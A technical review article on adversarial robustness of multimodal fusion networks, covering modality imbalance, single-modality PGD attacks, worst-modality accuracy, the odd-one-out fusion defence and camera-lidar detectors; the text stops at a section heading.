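# Modality imbalance as a limit on adversarial training of multimodal networks

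## How a fusion network comes to prefer one input, and how to tell whether a defence helped

A multimodal neural network combines more than one kind of input, such as the sound and picture of a video clip, into a single prediction. Each kind of input is a modality, and a network that encodes two or more modalities and merges them is a fusion network. Engineers build such networks for action recognition, driving and sentiment analysis, partly because they hope one modality will compensate when another fails. But experiments since about 2019 have shown that joint training often leaves a network relying mainly on one modality while the encoder for the other stays poorly trained. They have also shown that small, deliberately chosen changes to a single modality can make the whole network fail, even though the rest of its input is intact.

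Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, argued that these two weaknesses are connected and proposed a training method, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT), to fix both. If they are right, training a network to use its inputs more evenly should also make it harder to attack. This needs careful checking, because a defence can even out how the network uses its inputs without making the weakest input any safer.

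### Where the inputs meet

Take a classifier for Kinetics-Sounds, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips sorted into about thirty human actions that one can both see and hear, such as playing an instrument or chopping wood. An audio encoder $\varphi^a$ turns the soundtrack $x^a$ into a vector of features, and a video encoder $\varphi^v$ does the same for the frames $x^v$. In late fusion the network joins the two vectors end to end and feeds them to one linear classifier with weights $W$ and bias $b$. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, split $W$ into an audio block and a video block, which gives the class scores as a sum:

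$$f(x) = W^a\varphi^a(x^a) + W^v\varphi^v(x^v) + b$$

Each modality produces a score for every class, and the network adds these scores across modalities. A high score for the wrong class from audio can therefore outweigh a lower score for the correct class from video.

Early fusion merges the inputs before or within the first layers, so most of the network processes sound and picture together. Middle fusion keeps two branches and lets them exchange information along the way. *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) studies a design in which a module sits between corresponding layers of the two branches. The module averages each branch's feature maps down to a short vector, computes weights from the two vectors jointly, and uses those weights to rescale each branch's channels. A disturbed soundtrack can then change how the network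 processes the picture, so the sum above no longer holds.

Papers define "early fusion" and "late fusion" differently. *Confidence Falls Short* (Huang, Wu and Yang, 2026) uses "late fusion" only for networks that combine finished predictions, and calls joining feature vectors early fusion. Below, late fusion also includes the running example, which joins the features just before the classifier.

### Attacks on one input and on both

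A single-modality attack on the audio looks for the change $\delta_a$, no larger than a budget $\epsilon_a$, that raises the network's loss $L$ the most while the video stays clean:

$$\max_{\|\delta_a\|\le\epsilon_a} L\big(f(x^a+\delta_a,\,x^v),\,y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, define the attack this way for any number of inputs, and argue that it is the realistic case where the sensors are physically separate and unlikely to fail together. A joint attack perturbs everything at once:

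$$\max_{\|\delta_a\|\le\epsilon_a,\ \|\delta_v\|\le\epsilon_v} L\big(f(x^a+\delta_a,\,x^v+\delta_v),\,y\big)$$

*Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (Tian and Xu, 2021) treats single-modality and joint attacks as one problem, since setting either budget to zero turns the joint attack into a single-modality attack. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) uses the same formulation, with one budget per modality. The norm $\|\cdot\|$ defines the size of a change. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the budget limits the largest change to any one pixel or audio sample, and under the $\ell_2$ norm, it limits the overall length of the change. With the same two budgets, a perfectly executed joint attack is always at least as strong as either single-modality attack, because the attacker can leave one input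 unchanged.

Researchers cannot compute these maxima exactly for a deep network, so they approximate them, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a point inside the allowed region around the input. It repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version.

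In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, though they could not exclude isolated points with a far higher loss. Accuracy under PGD is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack, and a weak attack can put that limit much too high. In Tian and Xu's 2021 tests on MIT-MUSIC, a set of instrument solos, accuracy fell to 25.0% under a one-step attack on the video and to 1.9% under PGD. For attacks on the audio, the figures were 50.0% and 13.5%, and a variant of PGD with momentum lowered accuracy to 6.7%.

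Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the inner problem finds the worst perturbation for the current network and the outer problem adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on it. For a joint attack the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta_a,\,\delta_v} L\big(f_\theta(x^a+\delta_a,\,x^v+\delta_v),\,y\big)\Big]$$

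with both perturbations inside their budgets. The single-modality variant computes one attack on the audio and another on the video, and trains on the worse of the two, or on their sum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max\Big\{\max_{\delta_a} L\big(f_\theta(x^a+\delta_a,\,x^v),\,y\big),\ \max_{\delta_v} L\big(f_\theta(x^a,\,x^v+\delta_v),\,y\big)\Big\}\Big]$$

Defending against noise on all sources at once and defending against a fault in one source can favour different networks. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019) shows this for random noise and a linear model with two sources that share some of the useful information. The standard least-squares solution splits the weight on the shared information equally between the sources. This is the best defence against noise on both sources at once, but it leaves the model vulnerable to a fault in one.

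An example with invented numbers shows why. The target depends with weight 3 on a feature only source 1 carries, weight 1 on a feature only source 2 carries, and weight 2 on a feature both carry. If the model splits the shared weight equally, source 1 has weights 3 and 1 and source 2 has weights 1 and 1. Unit-variance noise adds an expected squared error equal to the sum of the squared weights it passes through, so noise on source 1 adds 10, noise on source 2 adds 2, and noise on both adds 12. If the model moves the shared weight entirely to source 2, these errors become 9, 5 and 14, so the worst single fault does less harm but the joint fault does more.

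### Why joint training produces a preference

The idea that jointly trained modalities impede each other's learning comes from a handful of papers published between 2019 and 2022. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, reported that a network trained on video frames alone reached 72.6% accuracy on the Kinetics action benchmark. Accuracy fell to 71.4% with audio added and to 70.0% with both audio and optical flow (a map of motion between frames). The larger network could have matched the smaller one by setting its weights on the extra inputs to zero, but training did not reach that solution. Wang and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting, which set in at a different rate for each modality, and proposed gradient blending, which reweights the separate losses. Fusing the features earlier, midway through the network, beat the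 frames-only network by only 0.2 points.

Peng and colleagues supplied the gradient explanation in 2022. It follows from the sum of scores in the running example.

1. By the chain rule, each update to the audio encoder is a product of two factors: the error at the network's output, and the effect of the audio encoder's parameters on the audio scores. The update to the video encoder has the same form.
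2. The second factor involves only the encoder's own modality. The output error is common to both.
3. For the correct class, that error is the predicted probability minus one, and the probability depends only on the summed scores.
4. If the audio is easier to learn, its scores soon separate the training clips. The probability of the correct class approaches one and the error approaches zero.
5. The video encoder's updates carry the same vanishing error, however poor the video scores still are.

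Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are two classes and the video scores favour the correct one by only 0.2. On its own, the video network would assign that class a probability of 0.55, an error of 0.45, and would keep learning. If audio scores that favour the correct class by 4 are added, the probability rises to about 0.985, and the error that reaches the video encoder falls to about 0.015, roughly a thirtieth of what it was.

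This undertraining is called modality imbalance, and the unequal reliance that results is called modality preference. To check for imbalance, Peng and colleagues froze each jointly trained encoder, trained a new classifier on top of it, and compared the result with a network trained on that modality alone. On VGGSound, a video dataset built around sounds, the fused network beat both single-modality networks, but each of its encoders did worse than the network trained on the same modality, with a larger gap for vision. A fusion network can therefore have good ordinary accuracy even though its encoders are weaker than they could be. Peng and colleagues' remedy, gradient modulation, slows the updates of the stronger modality.

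The shared-error argument does not apply directly to middle fusion. In the network Wu and colleagues studied, each branch has its own loss, but the fusion modules let one branch lower its loss with information from the other. They found imbalance there too. Their "greedy learner" hypothesis is that a network comes to rely on whichever modality it learns from fastest and then stops learning from the rest.

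*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, joint training equips only some of a network's encoders with good features. The proof covers late fusion with one-layer encoders, trained by gradient descent on idealised data in which either modality alone is sometimes insufficient. Which encoders succeed depends on how well each modality's features happen to align with the random starting weights of its encoder, so an encoder can fail to learn good features even when its modality is no less informative than the other. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports consistent evidence from experiments on stereo and multi-view images. The sources were equivalent by design, but early training still had lasting effects on how the network combined them.

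Later work has refined the gradient account. *PMR* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) measured the angle between the update an encoder receives and the update its own modality would produce alone. On CREMA-D, a set of acted emotional speech clips, the angle grew sharply during training. The dominant modality disturbs the direction of learning as well as its speed, which may be why enlarging the weaker encoder's gradient helped only a little.

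*Confidence Falls Short* (Huang and colleagues) found that, on CREMA-D and Kinetics-Sounds, the training steps that reduced the audio network's error also made it more confident. For the video network, the direction that reduced error was almost unrelated to the one that raised confidence, even when each network trained alone. Some of the gap in confidence therefore comes from the modalities themselves, and rebalancing the gradients would not remove it. In other data, competition between modalities does seem to be the main cause. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) tracked how much information networks took from colour images and from depth maps. The amounts were similar when the two modalities trained separately, but one fell behind when they trained together.

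Training each encoder alone for a limited time before joint training may help a network combine its inputs. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) tried 25 starting points for joint training, pairing audio and visual encoders that had each trained alone for one of five lengths of time. Synergy, the information available only from both inputs together, peaked at an intermediate amount of solo training. This result qualifies the advice in *Critical Learning Periods* to train all modalities together from the outset.

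### Informative, relied on, easy to attack

Discussions of preference often run together three properties of a modality that need separate measurements.

Training a network on one modality alone and recording its accuracy gives an estimate of how informative that modality is. On Kinetics-Sounds, Tian and Xu got 66.1% from video and 36.0% from audio. The accuracy depends on the encoder as well as the data, so it is a lower limit on how informative the modality is. *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2020) used a version of this test, training one audio-visual architecture with one input or the other set to zero. The two accuracies differed enough that the paper used different noise levels for sound and picture to make their contributions comparable.

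The drop in accuracy when a modality is removed from a trained fusion network, without retraining, measures how much the network relies on that modality. Wu and colleagues refined this into a conditional utilisation rate. They replace the information passing from one modality into the other's branch with its average over the training set, and record the share of accuracy the branch loses. In a hand-gesture network, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, while the depth branch lost 1% without colour.

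How easily an attack on it succeeds: run a single-modality attack of a stated size and record the accuracy that remains.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested an ordinary jointly trained network on Kinetics-Sounds. Its clean accuracy was 64.3%. Accuracy fell to 48.0% without video and to 23.0% without audio, so the network relied mainly on audio. A PGD attack on the video reduced accuracy to 61.6%, while an attack of the same numerical size on the audio reduced it to 11.0%.

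The attacked modality was thus the preferred one, as their argument predicts, but reliance and vulnerability are different quantities. Attacking the video did less harm than deleting it, while attacking the audio did more, because attacked audio supplies evidence for the wrong class and missing audio supplies none. Yang and colleagues argue that training selects a modality for how well it separates the classes, regardless of how stable its features are, and can therefore prefer a fragile one. Their vulnerability indicator combines reliance and fragility in a single quantity.

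In Tian and Xu's undefended network, on a slightly different selection of the Kinetics-Sounds clips, the weak input was video rather than audio. A one-step attack on video reduced accuracy to 26.4%, while one on audio reduced it to 36.4%. The two studies used different attacks and measured attack size differently, so the comparison is loose. Still, audio can't be assumed to be the weak input of Kinetics-Sounds, and the weak input has to be measured for each trained network and each kind of attack.

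### Worst-modality accuracy

Average accuracy over several attacks is a poor measure of whether a defence worked, because a network that ignores an input is immune to attacks on it. In 2021, Tian and Xu averaged accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds over an audio attack, a video attack and a joint attack. Their undefended fusion network scored 23.6%, while a network that used only video scored 34.5% because audio attacks could not affect it. Yet the video-only network was less accurate than the fusion network under the video attack (18.7% against 26.4%) and on clean data (66.1% against 72.4%). Tian and Xu instead proposed a metric that adds the change in clean accuracy to the change in the average, but the video-only network still scored 4.6 points higher than the fusion network on it.

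Worst-modality accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the single-modality attacks, each at a stated size, avoids the problem. For the video-only network it is 18.7%, which is worse than before. Clean accuracy has to be reported with it, because a network that gives the same answer to every clip loses no accuracy under attack but is useless. Also, a defence that raises clean and attacked accuracy by the same ten points may only have improved the classifier in general.

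The invented cases below start from a network with accuracy 0.60 under a video attack and 0.20 under an audio attack. Clean accuracy is the same in every case.

| | Video attacked | Audio attacked | Worst modality | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Weak input lifted | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Levelled down | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
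| Weak point moved | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.45 |

Only the first defence helped. Levelling down would rank best of the three by the gap between modalities, which rebalancing aims to close, but it gained nothing on audio and lost 0.40 on video. The last defence tripled accuracy under the audio attack, so a study that tested only audio, the original weak point, would report a large success, even though an attacker who switched to video would do better than before the defence was applied.

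Worst-modality accuracy is a lenient test because the attacker must use the same modality for the whole test set. An attacker who can choose a modality for each clip does at least as well. With accuracies of 0.60 and 0.40 under the two attacks, the clips the network gets right under the video attack might be exactly those it gets wrong under the audio attack, in which case this attacker would fool it on every clip. The max inside the single-modality training objective corresponds to this stronger attacker.

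### Attack sizes do not convert

Every number in the table depends on how large the two attacks were, and there is no natural way to compare their sizes. Yang and colleagues, in their 2022 study of single-source attacks, allowed changes of 8/256 to video frames and 0.8 to audio spectrograms, and for text they replaced one word per sentence. Tian and Xu used 0.06 for both inputs, but a change of 0.06 to a sound wave may be much easier to notice than a change of 0.06 to a pixel.

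The choice of attack sizes can reverse the verdict on a defence. Suppose the defence that moved the weak point is tested with a much smaller video attack. Accuracy under that attack falls from 0.63 before the defence to 0.45 after it, while accuracy under the audio attack still rises from 0.20 to 0.60. Worst-modality accuracy now rises from 0.20 to 0.45, so the defence that had failed appears to succeed. But if a defence raises accuracy, or at least holds it level, for every modality at every attack size, worst-modality accuracy cannot fall whatever sizes the tester picks. This is a strong reason to prefer results that show accuracy over a range of attack sizes for each input.

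Mismatched attack sizes also distort comparisons between single-modality and joint attacks. For the jointly trained network on Kinetics-Sounds, Yang and colleagues reported 26.8% accuracy under a joint PGD attack and 11.0% under an attack on audio alone. The joint attack looks weaker only because its size was 0.5, while the audio attack's was 1.0.

One way to put modalities on a common scale is to attack the encoded features instead of the raw inputs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, set each modality's budget to a fixed fraction of the length of its feature vector. On two datasets of video, audio and text, accuracy still fell much faster for some modalities than for others. This scale works even for inputs such as tables of patient data, where a small change to the raw input has no agreed meaning. But an attack on the features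 skips the encoder, which a real attacker has to go through. If the audio encoder magnifies small changes and the video encoder damps them, equal perturbations of the features require a much smaller change to the soundtrack than to the picture.

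## Three-input networks that fail when any one input is attacked

On all three tasks that Yang and colleagues tested, attacking any one input was enough to make an ordinary fusion network fail, even though the two clean inputs together ought to have outweighed the corrupted one. They presented this study of single-source attacks, in which the attacker can alter only one modality, at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2021 (the online copy dates from 2022).

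EPIC-Kitchens consists of 39,596 first-person clips of people working in kitchens. The network labels each clip with one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns, using video frames, optical flow and a spectrogram of the sound. KITTI is a driving dataset on which the network draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists, using a colour image, a depth map made from lidar points and another estimated from stereo cameras. The score is average precision, which is higher when the network finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. CMU-MOSI contains 93 filmed movie reviews, cut into short segments. The network uses video, audio and text to classify each segment as positive or negative, or to place it on a seven-step scale.

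The attacks used ten steps of PGD under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, except for the word replacement on MOSI's text. Video frames, audio and text had the budgets given earlier. Optical flow had the same budget as frames, and each of the three KITTI inputs had a budget of 16/256.

The standard network, which joins the three feature vectors before its last layers, named the verb correctly in 59.0% of clean EPIC-Kitchens clips. Attacking only the frames or only the sound cut accuracy to 0.1%, and attacking only the optical flow cut it to 0.2%. On KITTI, attacking the image cut average precision for cars from 93.5 to 14.3, while attacking the lidar map cut it to 1.58 and attacking the stereo map cut it to 3.57. On MOSI's two-way task, where guessing would score 50%, attacking the audio cut accuracy from 79.8% to 56.9%, while attacking the video cut it to 51.2% and attacking the text cut it to 39.5%.

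The attacker does not need to know how the network combines its inputs. Yang and colleagues also computed perturbations against a classifier that used only one modality, then gave the perturbed input to the fusion network along with two clean inputs. Verb accuracy still fell to between 0.5% and 1.5%.

### What dominance explains

On MOSI, attacking text did the most harm to a late-fusion network, followed by video and then audio. Networks trained on one modality alone ranked the same way, scoring 75.2% with text, 69.1% with video and 59.3% with audio. Dominance therefore accounts for the order of harm, at least in this network. The order reversed in a transformer that merged the three inputs early, where accuracy was 15.9% under an audio attack, 18.2% under a video attack and 27.5% under a text attack.

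EPIC-Kitchens has no such ranking, and attacking any one modality is enough to make the network fail. Sound alone predicts the noun least accurately, at 20.6% against 35.4% for frames, yet attacking only the sound cut the fusion network's noun accuracy from 42.1% to 0.0%. Scores this close to zero could hide differences that a smaller attack would reveal. But top-five verb accuracy, which counts a verb as correct if it is among the network's five best guesses, is also nearly level, at 25.0%, 24.6% and 21.2% under attacks on frames, flow and sound. The number of classes may be part of the reason, because an attacker facing 126 verbs only has to raise the easiest wrong one above the right one.

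The KITTI results even count against the dominance account. The colour image was the best single input for detecting cars (92.9, compared with 87.0 for lidar and 88.3 for stereo depth), but attacking it did the least damage when all attacks were the same size.

On EPIC-Kitchens, accuracy is already almost the same whichever of the three inputs is attacked, so a rebalancing method that only closed the gap between modalities would change little.

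### Why an average is not a vote

Yang and colleagues also tested a simpler design, mean fusion, which averages the class scores of three networks, each trained separately on one modality. They describe this as a form of soft voting. Verb accuracy fell from 56.8% on clean clips to at most 0.4% when any single modality was attacked.

Unlike a vote, an average of raw scores lets one modality outweigh the others, because nothing limits how large its scores can be. Suppose two clean modalities each score "cut" 3 points above "wash", and the attacker makes the third score "wash" 10 points above "cut". "Wash" wins the sum by 4 points, and so also wins the average. Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, in which the clean inputs keep the right verb near the top but the corrupted input raises another above it. Under attack, mean fusion almost never ranked the right verb first, but the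 right verb was among its top five in 48.0% to 64.2% of clips, about twice as often as in the standard network.

Averaging probabilities instead of raw scores limits the damage, because no modality can add more than 1 to any class, but one attacked modality can still change the prediction. If two clean modalities each give "cut" a probability of 0.4 and "wash" 0.1, and the attacked modality gives "wash" a probability of 1, the total is 1.2 for "wash" and 0.8 for "cut". The right class is safe only when its leads in the two clean modalities add up to more than 1, which is hard to achieve with 126 verbs.

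A true majority vote does better in settings where each voter is accurate. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) found it more robust than summing scores across several image classifiers. In *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024), averaging worked well against a few corrupted models but poorly against many. Majority voting stayed at about 96% accuracy, mainly because each model was accurate on its own.

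EPIC-Kitchens does not meet that condition. Verb accuracy is 39.6% from frames alone, 53.2% from optical flow alone and 40.7% from sound alone. If either clean input predicts the wrong verb, an attacker who controls the third input's vote can choose the same verb and give it a majority. The vote is therefore safe only when both clean inputs are right, which can happen in at most 40.7% of clips when the frames are attacked and 39.6% when optical flow or sound is attacked.

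Averaging can withstand an attack on one input when the inputs are nearly copies of one another. Yang and colleagues treated several frames of a video as separate inputs on UCF-101, another action dataset, and attacked one frame. When the network averaged its outputs over five frames, its accuracy fell only from 73.5% to 67.0%, but with two frames it fell from 72.4% to 46.9%. The more clean inputs there are with the same content, the larger the combined lead the attacker has to overcome.

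The same weakness appears in newer systems even when no input is attacked. *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (2025) uses the language model GPT-5-nano to assess text, audio and images separately, and weights each assessment by the model's stated confidence. The paper defines modality sabotage as a confident error in one modality that changes the final answer, and counts how often this happens.

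Mean fusion trained its three networks separately, so no modality could have held back another's learning, yet it still collapsed when a single input was attacked. Modality imbalance may make a network easier to attack, but networks can fail just as badly without it.

### Finding the odd one out

Yang and colleagues' defence learns to detect the corrupted input and leave it out. It adds two parts to an ordinary trained network, in which an encoder $g_i$ for each of $k$ modalities turns the input $x_i$ into features $z_i$.

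The first is the odd-one-out network $o$, a small network that reads all the features together and produces $k+1$ probabilities. Entry $i$ is the probability that modality $i$ is inconsistent with the others, and the last entry is the probability that all of them are clean. The second part is a set of $k+1$ fusion experts, small networks that each merge features into a single vector. Expert $e_i$ sees every modality except $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ sees them all. The merged features are a weighted sum:

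$$z_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(z)_i\, e_i(z)$$

If the odd-one-out network gives the frames a 0.9 probability of being the odd one out, 90% of the weight goes to the expert that reads only optical flow and sound. The other experts share the remaining 10% and still read the frames, so the frames are only partly excluded. An attacker can try to mislead the odd-one-out network, or to send a very large signal through the experts that still read the frames, despite their small weight.

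Each training step runs as follows.

1. The frozen encoders process a clean example. The loss penalises the odd-one-out network for any answer other than "all clean", and the whole network for errors on the task.
2. For each modality in turn, PGD computes an attack against the complete network, including the odd-one-out part, while the other inputs stay clean.
3. The encoder processes the attacked input. The loss now penalises the odd-one-out network unless it names that modality, and again penalises errors on the task.
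4. The step adds up these losses and updates only the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers.

The attacks are used both to train the fusion layers adversarially and as labelled examples for the detector. Freezing the encoders protects clean accuracy and can greatly reduce computation. On KITTI, the defence trains 6.8 million parameters and freezes 201.1 million. The reduction is much smaller on EPIC-Kitchens, where it trains 57.9 million parameters and freezes 30.8 million.

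### Results beside the oracle and the baselines

Yang and colleagues compared their defence with two earlier designs, adapted to the same tasks and trained on single-modality attacks. LEL+Robust takes its fusion layer from *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*. Gating+Robust, based on work from 2018, multiplies each modality's features by a learned weight before merging them. The oracle is a network trained only on the two clean modalities, which assumes the defender knows which input to discard.

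| | Ordinary fusion | LEL+Robust | Gating+Robust | Odd-one-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EPIC-Kitchens, verb accuracy (%)** | | | | | |
| Clean | 59.0 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 61.5 | – |
| Frames attacked | 0.1 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 48.0 | 55.8 |
| Optical flow attacked | 0.2 | 25.4 | 35.9 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Sound attacked | 0.1 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| **KITTI, car precision** | | | | | |
| Clean | 93.5 | 71.4 | 89.4 | 90.6 | – |
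| Image attacked | 14.3 | 3.95 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Lidar map attacked | 1.58 | 6.83 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Stereo map attacked | 3.57 | 9.39 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| **MOSI, seven-way accuracy (%)** | | | | | |
| Clean | 49.7 | 49.9 | 46.4 | 50.9 | – |
| Audio attacked | 21.4 | 39.5 | 38.3 | 42.1 | 49.1 |
| Video attacked | 19.8 | 35.2 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 47.8 |
| Text attacked | 10.0 | 21.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 40.3 |

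Worst-modality accuracy on verbs rises from 0.1% to 46.5%, which is higher than the best accuracy that a majority vote of the single-modality networks could guarantee. Worst-modality precision on cars rises from 1.58 to 85.1. Scores improve under every attack in the table, so at the one attack size tested for each input, the defence did not protect one input by making another more vulnerable. Clean precision on cars drops by 2.9 points, but when Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison over three splits of the validation data, the difference was smaller than the variation between splits.

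LEL+Robust on KITTI shows how a defence can fail even when it is trained on the attacks it will face. Under an attack on the image, its car precision was 3.95, against 14.3 for the undefended network. It did slightly better than the undefended network under the two depth attacks, so its worst-modality precision rose from 1.58 to 3.95, and the weakest input changed from lidar to the image. This gain of 2.4 points came with a 22-point loss in clean precision.

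The gap to the oracle measures how much accuracy a better detector could still recover. For verbs, it is 7.8 points when the frames are attacked and 1.5 points when the optical flow is attacked. The odd-one-out network identified the attacked input in 73.4% of frame attacks and 88.6% of optical flow attacks, compared with 25% for random guessing. It also misclassified a third of clean EPIC-Kitchens clips as attacked, but this did little harm because an expert that lacks one modality is often still right.

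The oracle's accuracy is an upper limit only for defences that discard the attacked input. A network that could still use information from a corrupted input might beat it. Odd-one-out fusion did so under the weaker attacks computed without the fusion network, reaching 58.0% verb accuracy when the frames were attacked, compared with the oracle's 55.8%.

To see how much of the gain came from detection, Yang and colleagues replaced the detector with one that guessed at random. On EPIC-Kitchens, accuracy under attack fell to 0.0% whichever input was attacked, and on KITTI, car precision fell to between 1.1 and 17.9. But on MOSI's two-way task, accuracy fell only from 66.1% to 63.0% under the text attack, and it rose from 73.2% to 74.5% under the audio attack. Detection therefore cannot account for most of the improvement over ordinary fusion on this task.

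A comparison with full adversarial training, which also retrains the encoders, is harder to trust. On the same MOSI task, Yang and colleagues report that full adversarial training had lower clean accuracy than their own method (61.2% against 82.0%) but slightly higher accuracy under attack. However, its accuracy under the audio attack was 74.4%, well above its clean accuracy. A properly executed attack cannot raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. The network may have learned to read the correct label from the perturbation, since PGD uses that label to compute the attack. The figures do not show how well full adversarial training would resist a stronger attack.

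It is unclear whether odd-one-out fusion would withstand a stronger attack. The attacker had full knowledge of the defence but used only ten steps of PGD to raise the task loss. Another attacker might first trick the detector into flagging a clean input, which would leave the corrupted input with only one clean input alongside it.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced stronger audio-visual attacks in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* and listed this defence among their baselines, but reported no result for it. Their data has only two modalities, which is a poor fit for a method that identifies the one modality that disagrees with the others. The evidence for the defence therefore still dates from 2021.

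### Why the defence needs a spare input

Rebalancing changes how much a network learns from each modality, whereas odd-one-out fusion leaves the encoders unchanged and selects one input to ignore for each example. Its accuracy under attack therefore depends on how well the network can classify from the remaining inputs. On MOSI, video and audio without text reach 40.3% on the seven-way task even with a perfect detector, compared with 49.7% for all three inputs. Better video and audio encoders could raise that accuracy. But Yang and colleagues had already trained each MOSI encoder on its own modality before fusing them, so undertraining caused by competition between modalities is unlikely to explain the low accuracy.

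The detector works by comparing inputs, so their content must also overlap. On KITTI, where a network can find cars almost as well from any one input as from all three, the detector was right at least 93.5% of the time, whether an input was under attack or all were clean. It did worse on EPIC-Kitchens, where the inputs complement one another more. When a clip's sound is only weakly related to its motion, a mismatch with the frames is hard to detect.

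A network with two modalities can't always tell which one was attacked, even if they overlap perfectly. Suppose the video features indicate chopping wood and the audio features indicate playing a guitar. The clip might show someone chopping wood with a corrupted soundtrack, or someone playing a guitar with corrupted frames. If the attack makes the features look like those of an ordinary clip, both cases give the network the same evidence, and no rule that only compares the features can be right in both. A third input that agrees with one of the two gives the network a basis for choosing between them.

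In practice, a two-input network may favor one input by default when the two disagree. On a test that pairs images of digits with audio, *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) found that one method of weighing the inputs often identified the image as the corrupted input when it was actually the audio. Another method, C²WM, showed less of this bias, so corrupted data can contain clues about which input is corrupted beyond the disagreement itself. The corruption in that test was noise, though, and an attacker could try to remove such clues.

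Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, describe a similar pattern in driving systems. They tested five networks with blurred or distorted images and with altered radar readings, attacking one sensor at a time. The camera attacks did severe damage, but erasing 70% of radar targets lowered one detector's average precision only from 0.575 to 0.559. They attribute the difference partly to networks discarding radar readings that conflict with the camera, which protects against false radar readings but not against false images.

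A third modality helps only while the other two are clean, because the odd-one-out network has no output for "two inputs are corrupted". The remaining input may still contain the answer. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) replaced two of three inputs (video, audio and text) with unrelated material, and human annotators judged that a system should decline to answer in at most 4% of cases. To use the remaining clean input, the defence would need experts for single modalities as well as pairs, and a detector that could identify the clean input when the other two are corrupted.

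For cars with only two sensors, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing each sensor's data with a model's prediction of the current scene, based on earlier frames and the car's own movement. The sensor whose data differed more from the prediction would then get less weight. They have not built or tested this. Because the prediction would depend on earlier fused frames, an attack already under way could corrupt it too.

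## A camera–lidar detector trained against attacks on one sensor

Odd-one-out fusion needs a third sensor to settle disagreements, so it does not suit a car that has only a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Designers could instead train the whole network against attacks on the sensor they expect an attacker to choose. Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik (2020) tried this in *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception*. The training often failed to protect the chosen sensor and usually made the other one easier to attack.

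### The detectors and the attacks

Wang and colleagues first posted their study in 2020 and later rebuilt it around YOLOv4, a detector that predicts all its boxes in a single pass. They trained the detector on KITTI and on Waymo, another driving dataset. They converted the lidar points into a depth map aligned with the camera image. The early-fusion detector takes the depth map as an extra image channel, while the late-fusion detector combines image and depth features before the layers that predict boxes.

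The single-modality attacks on the camera come in two versions. A whole-image attack may change any pixel, including road and sky, while a car-only attack may change only the pixels inside the boxes around cars. Lidar attacks come in the same two versions, but they move the points in space before conversion to a depth map. During training, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, or move lidar points by up to 0.3 metres.

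Without adversarial training, the fusion detectors were more accurate on clean Waymo data than detectors that used one sensor. Mean average precision (average precision, averaged over the types of object) was 0.361 for early fusion and 0.350 for late fusion, compared with 0.322 for the image alone and 0.238 for lidar alone. They also withstood an attack on one sensor better than a detector that had only that sensor.

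Despite that advantage, adding a sensor can make a detector easier to attack, since the attacker can target the new sensor. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated objects on a car's roof, with shapes and textures designed to hide the car or make the detector report cars that were not there. Against a lidar-only detector, the attack succeeded 32.6% of the time. Against a camera–lidar detector, it succeeded 15.3% of the time when the object was designed to fool the lidar branch and 49.6% when it was designed to fool the image branch.

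### Training against attacks on one sensor

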